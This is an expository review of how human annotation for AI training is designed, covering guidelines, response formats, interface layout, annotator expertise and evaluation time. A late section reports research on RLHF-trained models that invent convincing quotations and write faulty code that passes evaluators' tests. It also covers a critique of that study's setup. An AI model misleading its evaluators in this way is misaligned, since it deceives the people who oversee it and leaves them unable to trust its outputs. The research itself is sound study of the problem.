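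In prescriptive annotation, disagreement between annotators shows that someone misapplied the guideline or that the guideline is unclear, and the team should fix the problem. In descriptive annotation, disagreement may be what the team wants to record, although it can still come from carelessness. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets fall between the two. The designers of these datasets didn't discourage personal opinions or collect them systematically, so the labels neither reflect one view consistently nor show the range of views.

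To test how much the instructions matter, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered this second question with only a short definition.

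| Group | Average agreement | Agreement coefficient (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group's results suggest that asking about "criteria" does little if annotators don't know what the criteria are. Annotators in this group seem to have relied on their own views, and they disagreed about much the same posts as the first group. This is consistent with Coyne's account of fragmentation. It also suggests that rewording a question, as his table recommends, may not be enough to make annotators extend the designers' judgment.

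Prescriptive annotation closely matches Coyne's extension model. Descriptive labels can serve as a poll or a vote, but only if the right people gave them. Röttger and colleagues note that a representative picture takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per item, and that one project that recruited 641 people had them label just 15 examples. Prescriptive labels need fewer people, and anyone who can read the guideline can criticize the view it contains.

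### Construct validity

The detailed guidelines made annotators agree, but the annotators could have agreed just as well on a bad definition of hate speech. Construct validity is the extent to which a question measures what it is meant to measure. The "construct" is an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, democracy or helpfulness.

Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. Weerasooriya and colleagues also asked their annotators to predict what supporters of other parties would find offensive. Agreement between two groups about a third was highest when Democrats and independents predicted what would offend Republicans, yet both groups predicted badly. A team that had hired only Democrats and independents would have seen consistent labels and no sign that they were inaccurate.

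Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate AI systems face the same difficulties as social scientists and should use their methods. They distinguish four things that developers tend to conflate: the broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments for measuring it (such as guidelines and rules for combining answers), and the resulting measurements.

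The main example is text that demeans social groups. The broad concept covers every group and every idea of what counts as demeaning. A team might narrow it to women, people over 40 and disabled people, and to certain patterns of language, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The measurement would be how often these patterns occur in an output. The team would choose annotators, write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run a pilot only after making these decisions. The order matters because members of the groups can discuss a definition much more easily than they can inspect software or a scoring rule.

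Wallach and colleagues describe several ways to check the result. Disabled people might point out that the definition leaves out a pattern they find demeaning, such as calling them "inspirational". The counts should resemble those from another sound method of measuring the same thing, but differ from a measure of general hostility, since text can be hostile without demeaning a group. If users often complain about demeaning text, outputs with high counts should attract more complaints. The team should also consider the consequences of using the counts. For example, a filter based on them might block a disabled person who wants help writing about their own life.

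Developers often build the instrument without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models, gave crowd workers only a general definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype.

The same problem affects "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. If these annotators prefer different answers, they may only be interpreting the word differently. In that case, the team should ask a clearer question rather than train a separate reward model for each annotator. Asking the same people again might not reveal the problem, because each could apply their own meaning consistently. The team would have to interview annotators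 about how they understood the word, or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

### Does an overall score cover factuality?

In many pipelines, annotators give one overall judgment, which is assumed to reflect everything that matters, including truth. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this assumption on 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most of them written by language models of the time. One group of crowd workers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error. A different group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they considered important.

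The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the request had a much smaller effect. Four types of error had no effect, but these occurred in fewer than 1% of texts.

This probably makes overall scores look better than they are, because the crowd workers who marked factual errors missed most of them. They presumably caught the obvious errors, which people giving an overall score would also be most likely to notice. The evidence that the crowd workers missed errors comes from a second experiment, which used hidden instructions to make the models write in different styles. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves, about 60 per style, so the percentages are rough.

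| Style of the text | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative texts, where the crowd workers found the fewest. This distortion arose even though the instructions told the crowd workers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Texts that sounded more assertive also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

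Asking annotators about factuality separately does not guarantee that their answers measure factuality alone. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a text that the model had written for a different request. Such a text should be marked as irrelevant, but its factual accuracy is unchanged. Annotators nevertheless marked more factual errors in these texts, apparently because a bad overall impression affected their other answers.

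The influence also ran the other way, because the checklist changed what the crowd workers meant by quality. When they gave overall scores after looking for errors, almost every type of error was more closely related to their scores than to the scores of people who had given only a score.

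## Response formats, instructions and interfaces

Filling in Hosking and colleagues' checklist changed the overall scores that annotators gave. Other features of an annotation tool can change answers too, including the order of its questions, the examples in its instructions and any answers it suggests in advance. The response format determines how much of each judgment the tool records.

### What each format records

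Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool sweater. Answer A recommends chlorine bleach, which dissolves wool, and answer B recommends a hot wash, which shrinks it. An annotator who knows about wool thinks both answers are bad but B is slightly less bad. Each response format would record a different part of this opinion.

| Format | What the annotator records | What goes missing | Cost in time and consistency |
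|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | "B" | How much better B is, why, and that both answers ruin the sweater | Quick, but answers vary when the outputs are about equally good |
| Graded preference | "B is slightly better" | The reason, and that both are bad | A little slower, and one person's "slightly" may be another's "much" |
| Separate ratings | A: 1 out of 5, B: 2 out of 5 | The reason, and small differences between answers with the same rating | One judgment per answer, and some annotators are stricter than others |
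| Ranking | B's place above A and among any other answers | The distance between places, and whether even the top answer is good | More to read at once, but one ranking yields several pairs |
| Span marking | Highlights on "bleach" and "hot" | Why the words are wrong, and anything the answer left out | Requires close reading, and annotators may disagree about where a fault begins |
| Edit | A corrected answer that recommends blotting with cold water | The reason for the change | Slow, and two people may fix the same fault differently |
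| Free-text reason | "Both damage wool, but B leaves you with a sweater" | Whatever the annotator doesn't think to write | Requires typing, and reasons are difficult to compare |
| Rubric | "Safe for wool": no for both | Any fault that nobody listed as a criterion | Slow to write but quick to apply |

Collecting more detailed responses helps only if later steps use the extra detail. The InstructGPT annotators rated each output from 1 to 7 and also ranked the outputs, but the reward model learned only from the ranked pairs.

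Beck (2025) reviews research on annotation design in the doctoral thesis *Improving Annotation Quality* and considers the value of a "don't know" option unclear. The option saves undecided annotators from choosing a label that doesn't fit, but it also lets annotators skip an item whenever they have a slight doubt.

### Ratings and comparisons

Labs usually collect comparisons on the assumption that people are more consistent when they compare two answers than when they rate one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. The annotators judged 720 pairs of chatbot answers from an Anthropic dataset, with two people assigned to each pair. They rated each answer's quality from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same answers side by side. In the comparison, they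 could say that one answer was a little better, that one was much better, or that neither was better. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

Two annotators agreed on the winner 59% of the time when they compared the answers directly, and 54% of the time when the researchers worked out the winner from their separate ratings. Agreement coefficients, which correct for chance, were nearly identical at 0.40 and 0.38, so the experiment provides no good evidence that comparisons are more consistent than ratings. Ratings also have the advantage of showing when both answers are bad.

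However, the same person picked the same winner in both formats only 60% of the time, about as often as two different people agreed within one format. Only about a quarter of the most contested pairs in one format were also among the most contested in the other.

Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure related but different things. A person rating one answer might check it for errors, while a person comparing two might focus on their differences. But the annotators never repeated a task in the same format, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Only two people judged each item, so one careless answer could make an item look contested.

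### Comments, sketches and edits

When both outputs are poor, an annotator has to comment on one or repair it to show what a good output would look like.

Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, compared four formats for giving feedback on web pages that a language model had written in code. Each of the 21 professional designers in the study spent 10.5 minutes on each format: choosing the better of two pages, writing comments on a page, marking areas of a page and commenting on them (which the researchers called sketching), and editing the page in design software.

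The researchers then turned the edits, comments and sketches into preference comparisons. For an edit, the designer's version counted as better than the original. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the page's code to follow them, and the rewritten page counted as better. Six members of the research team looked at a sample of the pairs without knowing which page counted as better.

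| Format | Number collected | Average time for each | How often the team picked the supposedly better page | Language model trained on the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% | Worst of the versions tested |
| Comments | 152 | 1.5 minutes | 57.3% | No clear improvement |
| Sketches | 181 | 1.2 minutes | 63.6% | Best of the versions tested |
| Edits | 64 | 3.5 minutes | 76.1% | Better than the original |

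The team's agreement with the designers' choices was no better than chance. The designers may still have chosen carefully, because an automatic filter had already removed the worst pages and many pairs may have been about equally good. An edited page, by contrast, differs from the original because a designer tried to improve it. The percentages therefore reflect how clear the difference was within each pair more than how reliable designers are in each format, though a clear difference is itself useful for training.

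Sketches probably did better than comments because they were more specific. A typical sketch remark was "make this text larger", attached to a particular area, whereas a typical comment was that the page had poor information hierarchy. The language model that rewrote the pages could act on the sketch remarks more easily.

Edits also handle some disagreements better than choices do. Suppose the total price is hard to find on a checkout page. One designer might put it in a brighter color and another might move it to an empty area. The model learns from both edits that the original needed fixing. If the designers had to choose between two pages that both hid the price, they might pick different ones for unrelated reasons.

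Designers spent the same amount of time on every format, so the last column shows how much each format achieved in that time. The 181 sketches improved the model more than the 1,063 quick choices did. The researchers also used the sketches to train a newer model, Qwen3-Coder, and preferred its pages to those of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. However, the same six team members judged both tests. They didn't know which model had made which page, but they may have shared a taste, and each pair of models in the first test was compared only about 27 times. All the trained versions also built on an existing model for scoring designs, which brought some improvement without any of the designers' feedback.

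### Breaking long answers into claims

Interfaces can also make ordinary comparisons easier. When two answers are long, an annotator has to remember one while reading the other. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses GPT-4 to break each answer into short claims. The tool shows the two lists side by side, draws lines between similar claims, and uses lighter gray for claims that another program rates as less relevant to the question. Annotators can still read the original text.

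The researchers asked 160 crowd workers which of two answers was more helpful. Each person made five comparisons with the tool and five with a plain display. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels 66.3% of the time with the tool and 61.6% without it. The gain was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, among the 138 participants who were less certain of their answers. The tool added 18 seconds to the average comparison.

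A gain of 4.7 points matters more when people are close to guessing. If the existing labels were correct and the two answers equally likely to win, a judgment with 66.3% accuracy would carry about twice as many bits as one with 61.6% accuracy, which could easily justify 18 seconds. The existing labels came from other crowd workers, though, so "accuracy" here means agreement with someone else's opinion. With 160 people, the result is unlikely to be due to the choice of participants, but the experiment used only ten conversations, chosen to need no specialist knowledge, and the result might not hold for others.

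Shi and colleagues say the tool is a poor fit for judgments about tone, style or coherence. An apology, for example, may sound cold even though its list of claims looks complete. The tool could also introduce its own distortion, because a program determines what looks important. If it wrongly dims a safety warning, annotators may be more likely to miss it than they would in plain text.

### Rubrics and written reasons

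A rubric replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. It can show that both answers about the wool sweater failed, and why, but only if its author thought to include a criterion about the fabric. If the criteria cover only the wine stain, both answers might pass.

Meta's AdvancedIF project used rubrics as a training reward. Its F1 scores compare machines with people, so they don't show whether two experts would write the same rubric for a request, or whether two people would grade an answer alike.

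*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well people agree on narrow questions. The study covers AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf and may read the user's emails or calendar before sending a message. Crowd workers were shown two possible messages for the same situation and marked whether each one leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task needed. They also chose the better message and explained their answers. The final dataset has 1,350 pairs and 3,516 annotations from 599 people.

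| Question | Agreement between two annotators | Agreement coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Which message is better? | 78.1% | 0.61 |
| Does this message leak sensitive information? | 78.4% | 0.56 |
| Does this message omit something relevant? | 75.8% | 0.12 |

The narrow questions did not produce more agreement than the overall choice. The coefficient for omissions is low partly because annotators marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting something, so two people marking messages at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time.

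Another problem with the question about omissions was that annotators didn't see the emails and other records the agent had read. They could hardly know what was missing from one message unless the other contained it, so in practice they were comparing the two messages rather than judging one on its own.

Asking annotators for written reasons may improve their labels. Beck describes a 2020 study by Kutlu and colleagues in which quality improved when annotators were asked to justify each judgment. But when the justification was optional, experienced crowd workers were less likely to spend time on it. Beck therefore suggests collecting reasons in a small trial before the main project, to find out whether annotators are misreading a category or an instruction.

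Tamber and colleagues also used the reasons in training. One method gave a language model the annotators' labels and explanations for a pair of messages, then had it judge new messages for the same situation. Another trained a reward model to predict the annotators' preferences and their labels for leaks, without using their explanations. They trained three small agents with each method and measured the share of messages that neither leaked nor omitted anything. That share was between 13% and 19% before training, between 27% and 33% after training with the first method, and between 18% and 26% after training with the second.

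The explanations can't be credited with the whole difference, because the first method also had labels for the exact situation it was judging, including labels for omissions. The second had to generalize from other situations and had learned nothing about omissions. The models that measured the results also took the human annotations as input, which may have favored agents trained in a similar way.

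### Question order and screen layout

Survey researchers have known for decades that the order of questions affects the answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in annotation. They randomly assigned 917 crowd workers to five versions of a tool for labeling Twitter posts as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Every version used the same definitions, examples and 3,000 posts, and three people labeled each post in each version.

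| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per post, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per post, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All posts for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All posts for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

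Annotators applied both labels least often when the two questions shared a screen. They may have saved effort by ticking only the box that fitted best. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single-screen layout is the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks.

The researchers then trained copies of BERT, an older language model often used for classification, on the labels from each layout. They tested all the copies on the same posts, using labels from all five layouts. For offensive language, the copy trained on the one-screen labels had an accuracy of 77.2%, averaged over offensive and inoffensive posts, while the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, the results ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. The layout therefore affected the trained models slightly. There was no sign that models did best on test labels from the layout they were trained on, as they might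 have if they had learned a different idea of what is offensive from each layout.

The direction of the effect is hard to predict. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (2022), which reports an earlier experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, also compared one screen with two. Splitting the questions across two screens reduced the share of posts labeled offensive from 40% to about 34% or 35%, whereas it raised the share in the later experiment. Asking about hate speech first led to more hate speech labels in both experiments. A team can't apply a standard correction for its layout and would have to try several layouts on its own task.

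The order of the items also affects how annotators label them. Beck reports that annotators in the 2022 experiment judged a post less hateful if they had just seen a more hateful one. In a later analysis, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck and colleagues found that people became slightly less likely to label posts as hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. Neither result shows how order affects models trained on the labels.

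Showing the posts in a different random order to each annotator doesn't remove order effects, but it spreads them over all the posts, so they act more like random error than consistent bias. Random ordering conflicts with active learning, a way to save money in which a model repeatedly picks the item whose label it would learn most from. If the model picks similar or difficult posts one after another, its choices also determine what each post is judged against.

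### Wording and examples in the instructions

Small changes in wording can affect answers even when the question stays logically the same. In surveys, asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements gets different results from asking whether it should "allow" them. Wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts. Longer instructions can have much larger effects, as the detailed guidelines did in Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment.

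Examples in the instructions strongly influence annotators who write new material. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for which crowd workers had written questions or similar test items. For each dataset, they found the most common phrase in the instructions' examples. On average, this phrase appeared in 73% of the examples and 61% of the items the workers wrote.

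In one dataset about the duration of events, every example shown to the question writers used the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the questions they wrote. They could just as well have asked "for how much time" or "what is the duration of". To test whether some phrases were common simply because they suited the task, the researchers collected new questions for two datasets without showing the writers any examples. The usual phrases became much rarer.

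The copying also affected trained models. Parmar and colleagues trained language models on seven of the datasets, using only items that contained the common phrase. The smaller models scored 55.9 out of 100 on test items with the phrase and 42.2 on those without it. When the training data included every item, the scores were 56.4 and 52.4.

The clearest case was a dataset of numerical questions, many of them about football, such as how many yards a team gained. Adding questions without the usual phrases to the training data raised the score on such questions from 31.8 to 78.9. The score on questions with the phrases hardly changed, so the improvement probably came from the greater variety and not just from more data.

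The effect was smaller in larger models, with a gap of only 1.4 points after training on all the items. Today's models are far larger than any in this experiment and were trained on much more varied text, so the effect on them may be even smaller. But annotators still write demonstrations, prompts and rubrics, and training a more capable model doesn't stop them from copying examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend building a pool of varied examples during the project and showing each annotator a different random selection.

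### Suggested answers

To save time, many teams let a model fill in a label and ask an annotator to confirm or correct it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied how 2,784 crowd workers handled such suggestions. The tool showed them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, gave a figure for each "according to the AI", and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors.

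The researchers varied three things at random. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. The suggestions for the first three tables were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a bonus for accuracy. The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, for which four suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

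Participants who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer correct ones. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the participants' characteristics. Requiring the extra typing might improve the labels if nearly all the suggestions were correct, but would probably make them worse if most were wrong.

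Early errors made no difference, so participants don't seem to have formed a lasting impression of the AI from the first three tables. The kind of error mattered more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could recognize only by applying the definitions in the instructions. People who were more skeptical of AI were better at finding errors.

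Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them. In the research Beck reviews, suggestions seem to save time but also to make annotators too ready to accept the given label, especially when they are in a hurry. Several studies reported that quality remained high, but they measured it by agreement between annotators. That is a poor test here, because two people who accept the same wrong suggestion agree perfectly. For the same reason, adding a second annotator protects less against errors than usual.

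### Time and pay

Better pay attracts more annotators but doesn't reliably improve their work. Beck cites several studies in which higher wages increased the number of labels but not their quality. These results are hard to interpret because the wage can also change who signs up. Very low pay may still harm quality. One study of an online forum found that crowd workers there generally condemned cheating but thought it acceptable to put less effort into badly paid tasks.

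Annotators earn more by rushing if they are paid per label, and by working slowly if they are paid by the hour. Paying for accuracy seems to avoid both problems, but it improved quality in only one of four studies that Beck reviews. Beck and colleagues found no effect when they offered the most accurate 10% of participants a £0.75 bonus on top of £1.95 for the task. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best, and a bonus can't help those who don't understand the definitions.

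Bonuses also require a way to measure accuracy, which is difficult because the team doesn't already know all the right answers. It might instead reward agreement with the majority, but this would encourage annotators to guess what others think. If the team wants to record a range of opinion, such a bonus would pay annotators to hide their differences.

Telling annotators what their labels are for can also affect their work. In a 2013 experiment by Chandler and Kapelner, people who were told that their labels would support medical research were more likely to take part and labeled more items than people given no explanation, but their work was not clearly better. Quality fell only among people told that the researchers would discard their labels.

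Working slowly doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In the emissions experiment, the time people took was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy. After the researchers controlled for other characteristics, slower participants were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. People chose their own pace, so these results don't show what would happen if a team gave everyone more time.

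### How one interface changed in trials

Tamber and colleagues developed their privacy interface through practice runs within the team and then three trials with five crowd workers each. After these trials, they simplified the instructions and gave each person fewer items at a time. They also set a minimum length for written explanations and added warnings for contradictory answers.

In the final version, annotators read the guidelines, worked through a practice example and then judged six pairs of messages. After they submitted their labels and reasons, the tool showed a machine-written list of the information in each message and marked anything that appeared in only one message. The list didn't indicate whether any of the information was private or relevant. Annotators could then revise their answers.

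Having people commit to a view before they see the machine's analysis reduces the risk of anchoring that comes with suggested labels. They can still correct an oversight afterwards, such as a phone number they missed. But they have to compare the messages without help, which is the hard part that DxHF is meant to make easier.

Trials with five people can reveal confusing instructions or overly long sessions, but they are too small to measure whether a change improves the labels. They also did not prevent the problem with omissions. The team is more likely to catch such a problem in a trial if it asks annotators how they reached each answer and what else they needed to know. In this case, a short summary of the agent's records might have helped annotators, though they would have had more to read.

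### Design choices and their measured effects

| Design choice | Measured effect | Measured on | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings instead of comparisons (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | Similar agreement, but the same person named the same winner in both formats only 60% of the time | Labels | Moderate: same people and items, but nobody repeated a format |
| Sketches or edits instead of choices (Wu and colleagues) | Better web pages for the same amount of designers' time | Labels and trained models | Moderate: equal time for each format, but the research team did the judging |
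| Splitting answers into claims (Shi and colleagues) | 4.7 points more agreement with existing labels, 18 seconds slower | Labels | Moderate: 160 people, but only ten conversations |
| Using written reasons in the reward (Tamber and colleagues) | More messages without leaks or omissions | Trained models | Weak for the reasons alone, because the methods also differed in other ways |
| One screen or several (Kern and colleagues) | Offensive labels ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% | Labels and trained models | Strong that layout matters, weak on the direction |
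| Position in the task (Beck) | Slightly fewer hateful or offensive labels later on | Labels | Moderate, and the effect is small |
| Examples in the instructions (Parmar and colleagues) | Writers copied common phrases, and models did worse without them | Labels and trained models | Strong for the copying, but the models are old |
| Requiring a corrected value (Beck and colleagues) | Fewer rejected suggestions, with no clear change in accuracy | Labels | Strong for this task: a large randomized experiment |
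| Higher pay (Beck) | More labels, but not reliably better ones | Labels | Moderate: several studies, but pay may change who takes part |
| Bonuses for accuracy (Beck; Beck and colleagues) | Usually no improvement | Labels | Mixed: one earlier study found a benefit |

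## Who judges, and what they are able to judge

A response format can only record judgments the annotator is able to make. Suppose a chatbot recommends ibuprofen to someone with back pain who takes lithium for bipolar disorder. Ibuprofen can raise the amount of lithium in the blood to a toxic level. An annotator who doesn't know this will approve the answer whether the form asks for a rating, a ranking or an edit.

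### Competence, care and standpoint

Competence is the ability to judge the item. Care is the effort an annotator puts into judging it. Standpoint is the set of values and experiences that shape an answer when knowledge and effort don't settle it.

A diligent teacher with no medical training may read the answers to the lithium question carefully but lacks the competence to judge them. A pharmacist who skims 40 answers an hour may overlook the word "lithium". Even if two pharmacists both notice the danger, one may prefer an answer that suggests a safer painkiller, while the other prefers one that tells the user to call a doctor first. Their choice depends on how they weigh convenience against a small risk, which pharmacy exams don't test.

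Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their city should limit rent increases. An economist is likely to notice if the answer misdescribes the research. But answering also requires weighing the security of current tenants against the interests of landlords and of people still looking for a home, and economists may weigh these differently from the public. A panel with the right mix of tenants and landlords would represent those views, but its members might all fail to notice that the answer cites an invented study.

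An annotator's competence, care and standpoint need separate checks. Questions with known answers test competence, hidden attention checks test care, and a survey can record parts of an annotator's standpoint. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT annotators mixed the three, because a candidate could disagree with the researchers' labels out of ignorance, haste or different values.

It is also hard to tell afterwards which property an annotator lacked. For *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim et al., 2026), 24 linguistics students marked which sentences in TED talks expressed an evaluation, and of what kind. One student marked "And I remember we got really badly lost" as purely factual. The researchers suspected tiredness or inattention, and attributed other errors to limited English or unfamiliar subjects, but they inferred these causes from the labels and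 did not measure them. In talks about entertainment, the students agreed fairly well with one another about which sentences were evaluative but poorly with an experienced linguist, so the students may have had the same misunderstanding, which more care would not have corrected.

### Trained, expert and crowd annotators

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes how two groups at the Chinese AI company Baichuan judged the same 209 pairs of chatbot answers on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. One group was highly educated staff with several rounds of annotation training, and the other was people hired from the general public. For each pair, they picked the better answer or rated the two equally good.

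The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other saw none. The trained group therefore seldom reversed the public's choice. The comparison doesn't show which group was right. It also doesn't show how often two trained annotators would have agreed with each other, so some of the disagreement between the groups may have nothing to do with training.

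Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, went further and trained models on each group's labels. Crowd workers, students, a language model and an expert labeled the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. The easier task was to name the aspect of the restaurant that a sentence was about, such as food or service, and say whether the opinion was positive or negative. The harder task also required marking the exact words that referred to the aspect. Three crowd workers and three students labeled each sentence, the language model labeled it five times, and the researchers kept the majority answer in each case.

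| Who labeled the sentences | Agreement within the group, easier task | Model trained on the labels, easier task | Agreement within the group, harder task | Model trained on the labels, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 79 | 85.6 | 32 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63 | 85.7 | 51 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 97 | 84.9 | 90 | 66.2 |
| Expert | Only one person | 86.4 | Only one person | 71.5 |

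All figures are F1 scores out of 100, and the trained model is a version of Meta's LLaMA. On the easier task, it made almost no difference who labeled the sentences. Agreement among the students was low because two of them had misread the guidelines and marked every aspect that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral". This hardly affected the trained model, probably because the other students outvoted those two.

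Expertise mattered more on the harder task, where crowd workers often marked phrases that were too long or split one phrase into several. But the expert's advantage may be somewhat exaggerated. The expert was a doctoral student who corrected existing labels, and two annotators with similar experience had written the answers used to test the models. People who do the same kind of research tend to share conventions, such as where a phrase ends, and a model trained on those conventions scores better on a test that follows them.

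The language model's five runs agreed with one another far more than the people did, but on the harder task, a model trained on its labels performed worse than one trained on the students' labels. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

### What an annotator's background changes

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models about topics they chose. The researchers encouraged them to raise controversial or personally important ones. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

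The ranking of the 21 models changed with the participants' location. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia, another rose seven places in Africa, and a third fell four places in the United States. Standpoint was only one cause of these shifts. People in different places also raised different subjects, and some models did much better on controversial subjects than on everyday ones. Chance contributed too, since the order of the top ten models varied widely between random samples of 100 people.

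Comparing people who asked the same question better isolates the effect of standpoint. In one such group, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed within groups like this, though 14 people are too few to measure the size of the difference.

The researchers also simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. They drew groups from their US participants, let each group pick its favorite model, and checked how the whole US sample had rated that model. Groups of 100 men tended to pick models that the whole sample liked less than those picked by representative groups of 100 people. Groups of 100 white participants picked models that the whole sample liked slightly more on average, but that non-white participants liked less.

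No choice of model would have pleased everyone. The most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of winning against up to three others, so people usually preferred another answer. That is still well above the 25% expected by chance in a contest of four.

### Too little time to check

Even competent and careful annotators may not have time to check a long answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether training on human approval makes this problem worse. In one task, a model answered a question about a long text and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, although reading the whole text would have taken about 15 minutes. In the other task, experienced programmers had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

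RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but afterwards people accepted the models' mistakes more often.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. The trained models invented quotations and statistics more convincingly, and their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often. The higher pass rate is unsurprising, because the programming task rewarded passing the two simplest available tests. The researchers chose this reward after a pilot study in which people mostly wrote simple tests.

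Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious flaws in the original study's training setup. In the reading task, the reward model never received the text the question was about. The model being trained received only the beginning, which in more than 85% of cases was too short to answer the question from. Since it could not learn to answer correctly, it could earn a higher reward only by making its answers more convincing.

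Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full text and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (guessing would give 50%), and it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

The original figures are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but they are better evidence about the evaluators. People with three minutes accepted most of the wrong answers they saw, whatever had made the models persuasive. Rushed annotators are likely to make similar mistakes when they judge models that have learned to argue well in some other way.

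More recent models write answers that experts need hours to assess. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Sovrano AI had 47 business experts judge six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 413 questions came from the experts' own work, such as one about a decision on which a German company must first consult its works council. The answers averaged about 7,500 words, and an expert took about five hours to grade all six answers to a question. Reading them at an ordinary speed would take three of those hours.

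Two experts graded each answer. The correlation between their rankings of the answers to a question was 0.34, so they agreed about which of two answers was better roughly 67% of the time. Agreement was slightly higher, at about 71%, when the ranking came from a checklist of what a good answer should contain. These results suggest that five hours and relevant experience are not enough to make experts agree. The figures don't measure how often a polished but wrong answer misled the experts, because the questions had no answer key apart from the checklists.

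Arnal and colleagues conclude that human experts are still better than the models. The best model met the standard for a good answer on 57% of the questions. Human experts answered 33 of the questions, and 92% of their answers met the standard. The comparison favored the humans, because the people who wrote these answers had also written the questions and the checklists. They had also rewritten each question, about 30 times on average, until a smaller AI model's answer satisfied no more than 60% of the question's checklist.

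Users are even less likely than annotators to report a mistake. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a model look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Many of these users had sent only one message, so they had no occasion to object. In longer conversations with a failure, the share was 50%, so a developer who trains on complaints would still miss the failures in half of them.

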